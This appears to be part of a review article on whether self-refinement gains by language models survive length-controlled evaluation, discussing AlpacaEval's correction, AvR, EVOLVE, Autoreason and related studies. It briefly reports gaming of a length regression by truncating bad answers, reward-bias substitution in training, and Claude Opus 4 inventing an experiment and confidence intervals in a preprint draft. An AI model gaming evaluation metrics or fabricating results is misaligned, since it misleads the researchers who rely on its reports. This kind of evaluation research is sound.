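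To get the controlled rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and average what is left over all instructions:

$$W_{\text{LC}} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-u_x}}, \qquad u_x = \gamma_x\,(\psi_m-\psi_b) + (\theta_m-\theta_b)$$

Here $N$ is the number of instructions, and $u_x$ is what remains of the regression for instruction $x$. The result still behaves like a win rate in that the reference model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%.

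To apply this to self-refinement, one can treat each round's drafts as a separate system. The next table shows a typical question across the rounds of an invented loop. The reference answer has 2,000 characters, the standard deviation of the length differences is 800, $\phi$ is 0.8 in every round, and the instruction term is zero.

| Round | Characters | Length term | Model term | Raw rate | Controlled rate |
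|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | −0.37 | −0.20 | 36.1% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 2,800 | +0.61 | +0.10 | 67.0% | 52.5% |

In round 2, the draft is one standard deviation longer than the reference. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. Adding the model term of 0.10 gives 0.71, which corresponds to a raw win rate of 67.0%. Without the length term, the win rate is 52.5%. Over the two rounds, the raw rate rises by 31 points and the controlled rate by 7.5, so about a quarter of the apparent gain remains after controlling for length.

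In round 1, the two rates are equal even though the draft has grown by 25%. The correction depends on the draft's length relative to the reference, not relative to the first draft. If a refined system's two rates are nearly equal, either its answers are about as long as the reference answers or length hardly affects the judge's verdicts on them, but revision may still have added length. To find out whether a gain survives, one has to compare the controlled rates at round 0 and the later round.

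### Asking for more or less detail

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be as concise as possible or to "Answer with as much detail as possible." The table gives the raw and length-controlled win rates (%) under each prompt.

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, controlled | Standard, raw | Standard, controlled | Detailed, raw | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
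| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the length correction reduced the range from 41 points to 10. It had less effect on Claude 2.1. Asking that model for detail raised its raw win rate by 8.7 points, and 5.0 of those points remained after the correction. Either the detailed answers were better or the correction was incomplete, and the test can't show which. Since one extra sentence in the prompt can raise the controlled rate by up to 5 points, a refinement loop that gains less than that over several rounds is not clearly worth the extra computation.

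The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for a real improvement is modest (p = 0.07). Because this check compares different models, good agreement is less certain for refinement, where the comparison is between two drafts by the same model.

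### A gain that disappeared

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Recursive Thinking of LLMs*, report the three figures this comparison needs: raw win rate, length-controlled win rate and average length. Their method, Alignment via Refinement (AvR), trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct to criticise and improve its answers. They first fine-tuned the model on good revisions, with most of the text coming from the larger Qwen2.5-32B. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts. They used scores from a separately trained reward model to pick the better text in each pair. At test time, the model criticised and rewrote its answers in explicit rounds, with its weights fixed.

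| Model | Round | Characters | Growth factor | Raw rate | Controlled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 0 | 1,925 | 1.00 | 21.1% | 22.1% |
| | 1 | 2,234 | 1.16 | 25.7% | 22.8% |
| | 2 | 2,457 | 1.28 | 27.2% | 22.6% |
| After DPO | 0 | 2,179 | 1.00 | 37.0% | 36.2% |
| | 1 | 2,562 | 1.18 | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| | 2 | 2,963 | 1.36 | 50.8% | 35.5% |

After DPO, two rounds of revision raised the raw win rate by 13.8 points, but the length-controlled rate ended 0.7 points below its starting value. The answers grew by only 36%, far less than the texts in Javaji and colleagues' study, so even modest growth can accompany a large apparent gain. The second round added 1.6 points to the raw rate but took 3.6 points off the controlled one, so the best point to stop revising depends on which rate is used.

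The raw win rate of 51.0% and the length-controlled rate of 51.4% in the AvR paper's introduction come from two different models, though reporting them side by side gives a different impression. In a second stage, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to criticize and revise its work in one long passage before giving its final answer.

| Second-stage model | Characters | Raw rate | Controlled rate |
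|---|---|---|---|
| Before length training | 2,687 | 51.0% | 42.5% |
| After length training | 1,989 | 49.0% | 51.4% |

The length training used about 4,000 prompts for which the reward model's highest-scoring answer out of five was shorter than its lowest-scoring one. It made the final answers 26% shorter and lowered the raw win rate by only 2 points. Much of the removed text therefore can't have helped much, even with a judge that tends to favour longer answers. But neither second-stage model was scored without the revision passage, so there is no round 0 for comparison. Their high win rates combine the effects of training and revision, so it is unclear how much revision added.

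Zhang and colleagues found that the reward model tended to favour longer outputs, and they blame this for the verbose answers before length training. This bias may also explain the growth in length in the explicit rounds, since the same reward model chose the revisions used for training.

### A gain that survived

*Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a gain that length doesn't explain. Its method, EVOLVE, starts from the Llama-3.1-8B base model. During training, the model sees a question with a weaker answer and learns to produce the better one. It then refines its own answers to new questions, a reward model scores the answers, and the results become data for the next training cycle. At test time, the model revises each answer three times with fixed weights and the question still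 in the prompt.

| Training stage | Raw, direct | Raw, refined | Controlled, direct | Controlled, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.5% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 20.0% |
| First preference training | 18.6% | 27.1% | 19.1% | 28.8% |
| One further cycle | 33.5% | 49.9% | 32.7% | 50.2% |
| Two further cycles | 46.8% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 62.3% |

The final model's length-controlled win rate rose by 17.3 points, compared with 16.5 for the raw rate. The controlled gain was slightly larger than the raw gain at every stage, but we would expect it to be smaller if the judge had rewarded added length. The revision prompt probably helped, because it specified clearer, more accurate and concise answers.

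Zeng and colleagues don't report average lengths, so their growth factor can't be compared with AvR's. The raw and length-controlled win rates differed by 1.8 points before revision and 1.0 afterwards, which suggests that both sets of answers were about as long as the references. They report win rates only for the direct answer and the third revision, so it is unclear which round produced the gain.

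In one example from Zeng and colleagues, refinement improves an answer without lengthening it. The task is to find the total travel time of a trip with two flights and a delayed stopover. The direct answer begins with 20 hours, then adds up the parts and gets 23.5. The refined answer is 23.5 hours plus the length of the delay, which the question doesn't state. By a rough count, the direct answer has 130 words and the refined one 120. Zeng and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so it may not be typical.

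Gains on mathematics were much smaller. Three rounds raised the final model's accuracy from 71.9% to 73.6% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and from 48.7% to 50.1% on the harder MATH set. Better explanations would not count on these tasks, so the small gains don't contradict the win rates. But the refined EVOLVE answers had a higher length-controlled win rate than GPT-4o's 57.5%, which is surprising for a model with 8 billion parameters that solves only half of the MATH problems. The judge may have been rewarding some aspect of style that the length correction doesn't remove.

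### Loops without training in revision

Models that hadn't learned to revise gained little or nothing. When Zhang and colleagues had the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct refine its own answers, its raw win rate fell from 25.0% to 22.4% and its length-controlled win rate fell from 25.0% to 21.4%. The average length barely changed, from 1,956 characters to 1,952.

Eight of Zeng and colleagues' comparison models are versions of the same 8-billion-parameter base model and were not trained to revise answers. After three rounds, the raw win rate fell for all eight, by between 0.4 and 5.7 points. The length-controlled win rate changed by between −2.1 and +1.7 points, averaging close to zero. With 805 questions, a single win rate has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points, so most of these length-controlled changes are too small to interpret.

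The correction also matters for one model trained with repeated DPO. After revision, its raw win rate fell from 33.5% to 27.8%, but its length-controlled rate went from 34.1% to 34.5%. The likely reason is that the request for concision shortened the answers and the judge marked them down for it, so the lower raw rate probably doesn't mean that revision made them worse.

A stronger reviser did better. When Qwen2.5-32B refined Llama's answers, the raw win rate rose by 8.3 points and the length-controlled rate by 9.7, while the average length fell slightly to 1,943 characters. So an untrained loop can improve answers without lengthening them. But this isn't self-refinement, and Qwen might have scored just as well by answering the questions from scratch.

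All of these models are small and old. No one seems to have published length-controlled win rates for each round of an untrained refinement loop with large current models, which may be much better at revising.

### When the extra words are useful

Like the regression of score changes described earlier, this correction can't separate the effect of extra words from the effect of the useful content in them. A controlled gain of zero can therefore mean either that the extra text was worthless or that it was about as useful as extra text of that length usually is.

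Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, try to separate the two by splitting the quality of an answer into two factors:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) \times H(z \mid x)$$

Desirability, $D$, covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, roughly how much varied content the answer contains given the question. The published version, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, keeps this distinction.

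In a test of GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval questions, extra words helped only when they added relevant information. Concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons with the model's normal answers, and detailed answers won 65.8%. The entropy measure also rose, from 0.48 for concise answers to 0.57 for normal and 0.59 for detailed ones. Copying the normal answer three times left the entropy at 0.57 and won only 12.7% of comparisons. Answers of normal length full of broad, unrelated details won 11.9%.

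The entropy measure is a poor stand-in for useful information, though. Answers with unrelated details scored 0.58 and toxic ones 0.59, both slightly higher than normal answers, so only low desirability can account for their poor results in the formula. The experiments show that both factors affect the judge, but they don't test whether the factors multiply. They also don't establish that the detailed answers were equally desirable, since a more detailed answer could be more accurate.

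Without any revision, a short instruction to be relevant, logical and richly detailed raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate from 50.0% to 70.2%, Llama 3 70B's from 34.3% to 56.5%, and Qwen1.5 72B's from 28.3% to 48.9%. Each model's raw win rate rose more than the AvR model's did in two rounds. The fresh answer suggested earlier as a control should therefore be generated with a good prompt that asks for detail. Otherwise, a study may attribute a gain to the refinement loop that one instruction could have produced.

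### References of matching length

Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference of similar length instead of using regression to predict the result at equal length. GPT-4 Turbo writes five reference answers to every question, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares a 512-word answer, for example, with the reference from the 400–600 band.

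Hu and colleagues compared both methods with human choices. Each row of the table is a way of prompting GPT-4 Turbo or altering its answers, and each number is a win rate in percent.

| Answers | People, original reference | Judge, original reference | Controlled rate | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
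| Relevant, logical and detailed | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Three copies | 0.9 | 12.7 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 8.7 |

They conclude that the controlled rate is badly out of line with human preference, because it differs from people's choices against the original reference by an average of about 13 points. This comparison is unfair because the people saw answers of unequal length, while the controlled rate estimates the result at equal length. Their choices against the matched references are a better standard, and the controlled rate differs from them by less than 5 points on average. AdapAlpaca still does better, at about 2.7 points, but its advantage is much smaller than it first appears.

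The length-controlled win rate is 5.6 points too high for the concise answers and 4.8 and 6.7 points too low for the two detailed kinds, so it seems to overcorrect when the extra words are useful. For the three copies, where the extra words are worthless, it is closer to the human result than AdapAlpaca is.

This gives a rough way to adjust the AvR result. If the correction underrated the twice-revised answers by 5 to 7 points, their real gain at equal length would be about 4 to 6 points instead of −0.7. That is still less than half the raw gain of 13.8. The adjustment comes from a different writer and only two prompts, so it gives a plausible size for the error, not a corrected estimate of the gain.

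AdapAlpaca has its own drawbacks for measuring refinement. When a text grows from 350 to 700 words, its reference changes from the 200–400 word band to the 600–800 word band, so the two rounds are compared with different references. If GPT-4 Turbo writes worse answers at the longer length, the win rate can rise even if the text hasn't improved. The bands are also wide enough to pair a 210-word draft with a 390-word reference, and drafts above 1,000 words have no reference.

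### Drafts much longer than the reference

The regression is least reliable when a loop adds a lot of length. Hu and colleagues calculated length-controlled win rates for GPT-4 Turbo's answers in the five bands, using the original AlpacaEval answers as the reference.

| Average words | Raw rate | Controlled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
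| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The correction works fairly well for answers of up to 708 words, with the raw rate varying by 50 points and the controlled rate by about 10. In the longest band, the controlled rate drops by 18 points while the raw rate drops by only 4. The longest answers may be worse, since GPT-4 Turbo had to write at least 800 words even for simple questions. But the much larger drop in the controlled rate suggests that the correction itself has become unstable. The answers in this band are about 2.5 times as long as the reference answers, and many loops in Javaji and colleagues' experiments produced more growth than that.

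If every refined answer is two to four standard deviations longer than its reference, the tanh in the formula's length term is between 0.96 and 1.00 for every question. The length term is then almost constant, and the regression can hardly distinguish it from the model term. Because no pairs have similar lengths, the controlled win rate is an extrapolation of how the judge would choose without a length difference.

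A safeguard against cheating adds to the problem. Without it, a model could shorten its worst answers so that the regression attributed their poor results to length. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and keeping only the good ones that were close to the reference in length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the controlled rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a weak penalty that keeps $\phi$ small, which reduced the controlled rate for these answers to 12.2%. When a refinement loop makes nearly every answer much longer, the same penalty favours attributing the higher scores to the model term, so the controlled rate could count some of the effect of length as a gain from refinement.

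A simpler method averages two win rates, one for the questions where the tested answer is longer than the reference and one for those where it is shorter. This method is even less suitable for refinement, because after a few rounds there may be almost no shorter answers.

The formula also assumes that length affects all questions in the same way and in one direction. But more detail may help with a travel plan and hurt with a question about a date. A judge may also score somewhat longer answers higher and much longer ones lower, as the fall in the raw rate above 708 words suggests, and the tanh curve can't rise and then fall. Judges from 2026 tend to mark down padding, which could make $\phi$ negative. Setting the length term to zero would then remove the penalty and raise a padded draft's score.

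### Does removing the reward for length move the problem elsewhere?

If a judge also rewards confidence or headings, a system that can no longer gain by writing more may gain by sounding surer or adding structure. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this in training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning to raise its score from a reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

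$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}}{100}$$

Here $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the answer. With $\lambda = 4$, the penalty is 4 points per 100 tokens. They ran the training four times each with $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8.

The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer factual questions correctly on TriviaQA, where it has to write the answer itself. Its results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

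Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction succeeded, moved the bias to another feature, or made the answers worse. These outcomes differ in the answers the model writes after optimising against the corrected score, which aren't in the fixed set. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on reducing such biases reported enough to rule out the bad outcomes.

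Using the length-controlled win rate once to evaluate a finished loop doesn't change the drafts. The risk arises when someone optimises for it, for example by using it to choose the revision prompt, the stopping round or the best draft. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing corrections by using the corrected score to pick the best of several answers. A loop that keeps its highest-scoring draft does much the same thing, so substitution seems possible even when the model's weights are fixed, though their experiment doesn't test this.

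This would be worth checking for AvR's length training, which raised the controlled rate by 8.9 points while making the answers shorter. That is a good result if nothing else got worse, but Zhang and colleagues report no measure of confidence or factual accuracy for those answers. Those measures are also missing for EVOLVE's large controlled gain. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression can include other features, such as lists, which would help show whether formatting explains part of a gain. Lamparth and colleagues' proof implies that adding features isn't enough, because the content of the drafts still needs to be checked. A refinement study would therefore need to count headings and lists at round 0 and in the final round, measure how certain the text sounds, and verify a sample of its factual claims.

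## Do the gains survive when drafts are held to the same length?

Few studies have compared revised texts at the same length. The most detailed, the Autoreason preprint of April 2026, has mixed results. When SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT cut the final texts for one task to a common length, their method kept its lead over three simpler refinement loops but lost to a fourth that made only minimal edits. When they used tasks with a word limit, the ranking of the methods reversed, largely because two of them ignored the limit. Neither test included the first draft, so neither directly measures the apparent gain from revision. In an older experiment that compared successive drafts of news summaries at a fixed length, most of the benefit came from the first rewrite.

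### Cutting a text and limiting the task

Both approaches aim to give the judge texts of similar length, so they don't need a regression to estimate what would have happened at equal length, but each also changes something other than length.

Cutting texts after they are written doesn't change how the model writes them, but it removes the end, where a report usually puts its conclusion. If a 900-word draft and its 1,800-word revision are both cut to 900 words, the judge compares a whole text with half of one. Soumik's test with truncated answers showed that judges detect this. A cut can therefore make a real improvement look like a loss, and it can also help a text that ends in padding.

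A word limit avoids half-finished texts, but it changes the writer's task. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) found that the instruction "Be concise" shortened three open models' answers by 36% to 50%, and that the models wrote different, smaller answers instead of deleting repetition. So a loop that does well under a 500-word limit may just be good at choosing what to leave out, and its success is weak evidence of whether the extra words in its unlimited drafts were useful. If the judges know about the limit, they can also mark down an overlong text for breaking it, however good the writing is.

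*Beyond Truncation* tested a method that shortens text by deleting only redundant phrases, meaning those whose content the rest of the text should imply. At the same length, this method beat plain truncation in three model families. But when readers checked the deletions, they found that most had harmed the answer, even though they had passed automatic checks. A more cautious version reduced the harm about sixfold. There seems to be no neutral way to shorten a text, so the result of an equal-length comparison depends partly on how the experimenter equalizes the lengths.

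A cap on output tokens tests the effect of length only if it is low enough to shorten the drafts. Wu and colleagues capped GPT-5.5's revised abstracts at 700 tokens, far more than an abstract normally needs, so the cap can't explain why the abstracts' length stayed stable.

### Autoreason against four simpler loops

In Autoreason, the loop described earlier, a panel of three judges chooses between the unchanged draft, a revision and a synthesis of the two. The judges aren't told which version is which, and every role uses a fresh copy of the model without the earlier history.

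SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT compared it with four loops that each ran for 15 rounds from the same first draft. One used only the prompt "Improve this document." In a conservative loop, they asked for minimal improvements and ruled out new sections or significant expansion. In a harsh-critic loop, they told the model to fix every weakness it found, and in a critique-and-revise loop, they had it list the weaknesses before revising. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and judged all the texts. The table gives Borda scores from seven final judges, with a maximum of 35.

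| Method | One round, average of five tasks | Full run, average of five tasks | Full run, go-to-market strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoreason | 22.2 | 27.8 | 35 |
| Critique-and-revise | 28.4 | 22.4 | 13 |
| Harsh critic | 29.0 | 22.0 | 18 |
| Conservative | 7.6 | 17.6 | 21 |
| Improve this | 17.8 | 12.2 | 18 |

Autoreason ranked only third after one round, so its advantage appeared over many rounds. Because the scores are relative, this could mean its texts improved or the others got worse.

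On the strategy task, critique-and-revise produced a draft of 2,225 words after 15 rounds. The first draft probably had about 900 words, since a variant of Autoreason that never changed its first draft ended with 907. If so, critique-and-revise made the draft about 2.5 times as long, and Autoreason, which stopped at 1,800 words, made it about twice as long.

Autoreason makes about six model calls per round, or 60 to 150 per task, compared with 15 to 30 for a simple loop. To account for the difference, SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT ran critique-and-revise for 90 rounds on the strategy task. The extra 75 rounds added only 208 words, but the text scored 11 out of 21, compared with 16 for the 15-round version. Late rounds can evidently make a text worse without making it much longer.

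In that comparison, Autoreason scored 15 points and 15 rounds of critique-and-revise scored 16. This is hard to reconcile with the main result for the same task, where all seven judges ranked Autoreason first. The Autoreason text was shorter this time, at 1,539 words, so it probably came from another run. If two runs on the same task can differ this much, a single run per task is weak evidence.

### The comparison at 1,465 words

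For the length test, SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT cut the final texts for the strategy task to their median length of 1,465 words. Seven judges then compared Autoreason's text with each of the others.

| Autoreason compared with | Judges for Autoreason | Judges for the other text |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh critic | 7 | 0 |
| Improve this | 7 | 0 |
| Critique-and-revise | 7 | 0 |
| Conservative | 1 | 6 |

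Autoreason won 22 of the 28 votes. The preprint gives the total as 21, as does SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT's code repository, probably because both leave out the single vote against the conservative loop.

The 7–0 result against critique-and-revise is weak evidence about the effect of length, because critique-and-revise had the longer text before the cut and a preference for length would have worked against Autoreason. The cut also removed a third of the critique-and-revise text but less than a fifth of Autoreason's, if the test used the 1,800-word version.

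The conservative loop is the more informative comparison because it tends to produce shorter texts. All seven judges ranked Autoreason above it before the cut, but six of the seven preferred the conservative text afterward. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT take this to mean that the conservative text does well once verbosity no longer counts. If so, Autoreason's earlier lead depended on length.

The way the texts were cut could also explain the result. Cutting to the median length shortened only the two longest of the five texts, and the other three, which had at most 1,465 words each, stayed whole. If the conservative text was one of those three, the judges compared a complete document with one that had lost its ending, and the two may still have differed in length. Compressing both texts to the same length while keeping their conclusions would help show which explanation is right.

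The test also covers only one task, and its judges were presumably copies of the model that wrote the texts. Seven copies of one model are likely to share preferences, so a 7–0 result is much weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent readers.

Human experts could make this comparison. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote at three intended quality levels. The lawyers' choices between pairs of documents matched the intended order much better than their rubric scores did, with average rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.15 respectively. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT have prepared blinded texts for human raters, including the unrefined first drafts, but their preprint has no human ratings.

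### Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without a word limit

With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, every judge ranked Autoreason last on an open task, the design of a notification system. It scored 7 out of 35, while critique-and-revise scored 31. Autoreason's loop ran for 50 rounds without stopping. The unchanged draft won only 6 of them, and the synthesis won more than 30.

SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT then tried to stop this drift with a verifier, which checked whether each judge's reasoning reflected real quality or just a preference for length and detail. The verifier consistently confirmed the judges' preference for the synthesis, and the unchanged draft won 1 of 15 rounds. The earlier rate of 6 in 50 would predict about two wins, so the verifier made no clear difference. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT conclude that each choice was right by itself and that the harm built up over many rounds. That is possible,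 but a verifier with the same preference for length as the judges would also have confirmed their choices.

A stricter rule that required a new version to win by at least two points did stop the loop after 15 rounds. But the resulting text scored 23 out of 49 in a wider comparison, against 39 to 43 for texts from the harsh-critic, improve-this and critique-and-revise loops.

The ranking changed when the tasks had a word limit.

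| Task | Limit | Autoreason | Improve this | Conservative | Harsh critic | Critique-and-revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification system | none | 7 | 30 | 14 | 23 | 31 |
| Startup pitch | 500 words | 30 | 27 | 25 | 13 | 10 |
| Incident report | 600 words | 26 | 28 | 30 | 9 | 12 |
| AI policy memo | 500 words | 31 | 26 | 27 | 7 | 14 |

The Autoreason pitch had 632 words and the critique-and-revise pitch had 932, which is 26% and 86% over the 500-word limit. The judges' prompt included the task, so they could penalize a pitch for exceeding the limit.

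The scores suggest that they did. Each judge gave 1 point for last place and 2 for second-to-last, so two texts that all seven judges put in the bottom two places would get 7 × (1 + 2) = 21 points between them. The harsh-critic and critique-and-revise texts together got 21 points for the incident report and 21 for the memo, so every judge ranked both of them below all the others. For the pitch, they got 23 together. The three remaining methods therefore averaged 28 points for the report and the memo, and about 27 for the pitch, regardless of how good their writing was.

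Against that average, Autoreason did somewhat better on the pitch and memo and worse on the report. Over the three tasks it averaged 29.0, compared with 27.3 for the conservative loop and 27.0 for "improve this". Its lead over the conservative loop is about a quarter of a rank per judge. The conservative loop also did much better on the limited tasks than on the open one, so the limits seem to favor restrained methods in general, not just Autoreason. The other two loops may have scored low more because they broke the limits than because their prose was bad.

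The reported word counts for the tasks with length limits are not fully consistent. According to the preprint, the harsh-critic and critique-and-revise loops expanded their texts to between 1,467 and 2,773 words, but the pitch was 932 words. The range may cover only some of the six texts. If it covers the report and memo, those texts were at least two to three times their length limits, which would explain the judges' unanimous rankings.

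Autoreason's score of 31 against the other methods on the memo task may be higher than its typical result, because it came from the best of five runs by SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT. The 500-word limit kept the memos much shorter than the open-task texts, but their final lengths still ranged from 481 to 853 words, and none of the five runs stopped by itself within 25 rounds.

The tasks with a word limit also restricted the facts. The pitch had to use eight fixed facts, and each rule in the memo had to refer to a given fact. In a guide to the method, SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT list a word count by itself among the constraints that don't work, because the judges then reject drafts "for length, not quality". If they are right, limiting the facts may have helped more than limiting the words. Running the notification task with and without a word limit, changing nothing else, would test this.

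Nous Research's *Research Paper Writing*, a guide for AI agents, already gives advice based on these results. It recommends critique-and-revise or a single draft when a strong model has an open task, but the evidence for this comes from one task. It recommends Autoreason when the task is constrained, based on two wins out of three.

### When refinement shortens the text

With the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, the simple loops deleted text, and Autoreason's perfect scores may be partly due to its longer answers. Seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges ranked six texts per task, this time including the first draft, and the maximum score was 42. The table shows the lengths and scores that SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT report for three of the texts on each task.

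| Task | First draft | Autoreason | Shortened text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 345 words, 35 points | 476 words, 42 points | Harsh critic: 102 words, 18 points |
| Policy memo | 331 words, 31 points | 407 words, 42 points | Critique-and-revise: 137 words, 12 points |
| Go-to-market strategy | 205 words, 35 points | 388 words, 42 points | Conservative: 78 words, 24 points |

Critique-and-revise cut Haiku 3.5's outputs by 59%, a figure that comes from one memo. The repository's range of 59% to 70% for critique-and-revise also includes reductions of 62% and 70% from two other loops.

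On every task, the longest of these three texts scored highest and the shortest scored lowest. A 78-word business strategy has probably lost something important, so the low scores may not reflect a bias against short texts. The gap between the first draft and Autoreason's version is harder to interpret, because the winning texts were 23% to 89% longer and no test compared them at equal length.

The gain over the first draft was also less certain when Haiku 3.5 served as its own judge. Autoreason scored higher than the first draft on the strategy task (25 to 14), the same on the memo (19 each) and lower on the pitch (18 to 22). The preprint reports this as two wins out of three, but the scores are one win, one tie and one loss. The results with Sonnet 4 as judge are therefore better evidence for feedback from a stronger model than for self-refinement.

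### Keeping the old draft as a remedy

A loop that can keep its current draft can avoid needless growth, provided the judge rejects revisions that aren't improvements. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version of this idea. One model revises an answer and then compares the old and new versions for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. The loop ends the first time the model doesn't choose the new version, or after ten rounds.

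In 74% of cases, GPT-4 preferred answers from Cayir and colleagues' loop, which includes a judge, to answers from the same kind of loop without one. In one example, the loop without a judge made the answer wordier with each revision, while the loop with a judge stopped and kept its second answer. If that example is typical, the winning answers were usually shorter, so a preference for length is unlikely to explain the 74%. On three sets of questions, the final answers from the loop with a judge also won 85% to 89% of comparisons with answers written in one attempt. Those are raw win rates, so they don't show how much of the gain would remain at equal length.

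Autoreason stops once the unchanged draft has won twice in a row. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT argue that one win is too few, because in 94% of their runs a later version replaced the draft that had won once. But a replacement isn't always an improvement. When they let the strategy loop continue past its stopping point at round 15, six of seven judges preferred the version from round 15 to the one from round 25.

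SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT also report that judges that reason step by step stop the loop sooner and avoid verbosity bias. On the strategy task, these judges cut the rounds from 14 or 15 to 5. They are prompted to consider whether the level of detail is "appropriate or bloated", which could well help. However, five repeated runs of the same task took 6, 8, 14, 17 and more than 30 rounds, so a single run that took 5 could be chance. Step-by-step judges didn't prevent the drift with Sonnet 4.6, and in Soumik's tests, step-by-step reasoning increased GPT-4o's preference for longer answers.

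Stopping also can't add what is missing, and the models in *RefineBench* often stopped with incomplete answers.

Programming tests measure refinement without rewarding length itself. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT tested a different version of Autoreason on 150 competition problems. This version has no judge panel, and the model analyses why its program failed before revising it. The table shows the share of problems solved on hidden tests.

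| Model | Autoreason | Critique-and-revise | No revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 74% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40% | 35% | 38% |

Critique-and-revise scored between 3 points lower and 1 point higher than no revision. Autoreason did slightly better with three of the four models, but its lead with Sonnet 4.6 was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). For Sonnet 4, the clearest gain was on 53 problems that both Autoreason and the unrevised method failed at first. Autoreason later solved 33 of them, while further attempts without revision solved 23 (p = 0.041).

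The table gives Sonnet 4's unrevised score as 59%, but the counts for easy, medium and hard problems put it at 55%. The baseline is described as the best of six attempts, but for Haiku 3.5 the preprint lists a single attempt and the best of six separately, at 38% and 31% respectively. These errors deserve attention because a model helped write the preprint. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT report that Claude Opus 4 invented an experiment and some confidence intervals in an early draft. A critic with access to the real data caught these, but other mistakes may have survived.

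### News summaries at a fixed length

In *From Sparse to Dense*, Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rewrite summaries of 100 news articles to add detail without adding words. One prompt produced five versions of each summary. For each new version, GPT-4 named one to three relevant people, places or other entities that were missing, then compressed the text to fit them in. Average length stayed between 67 and 72 tokens while the number of entities almost doubled. This differs from ordinary self-refinement because all five versions come from a single response, but it tests whether a rewrite can improve a text without lengthening it.

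Four of the researchers read all five versions of each summary in random order and picked the best. GPT-4 rated each version separately on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version | Tokens | Entities | Best in the readers' view | Informativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 6.4 | 8.3% | 4.34 | 4.96 |
| 2 | 67 | 8.7 | 30.8% | 4.62 | 4.92 |
| 3 | 67 | 9.9 | 23.0% | 4.67 | 4.84 |
| 4 | 69 | 10.8 | 22.5% | 4.74 | 4.75 |
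| 5 | 72 | 12.1 | 15.5% | 4.73 | 4.61 |

The first rewrite brought a clear gain at almost the same length, but the prompt had deliberately asked for a vague first version full of filler. The gain therefore partly reflects readers' preference for content over padding. An ordinary GPT-4 summary of about 70 tokens contained 8.5 entities, nearly the same as version 2. Version 2 may therefore be the fairer starting point, and readers did not choose any later version more often than that one.

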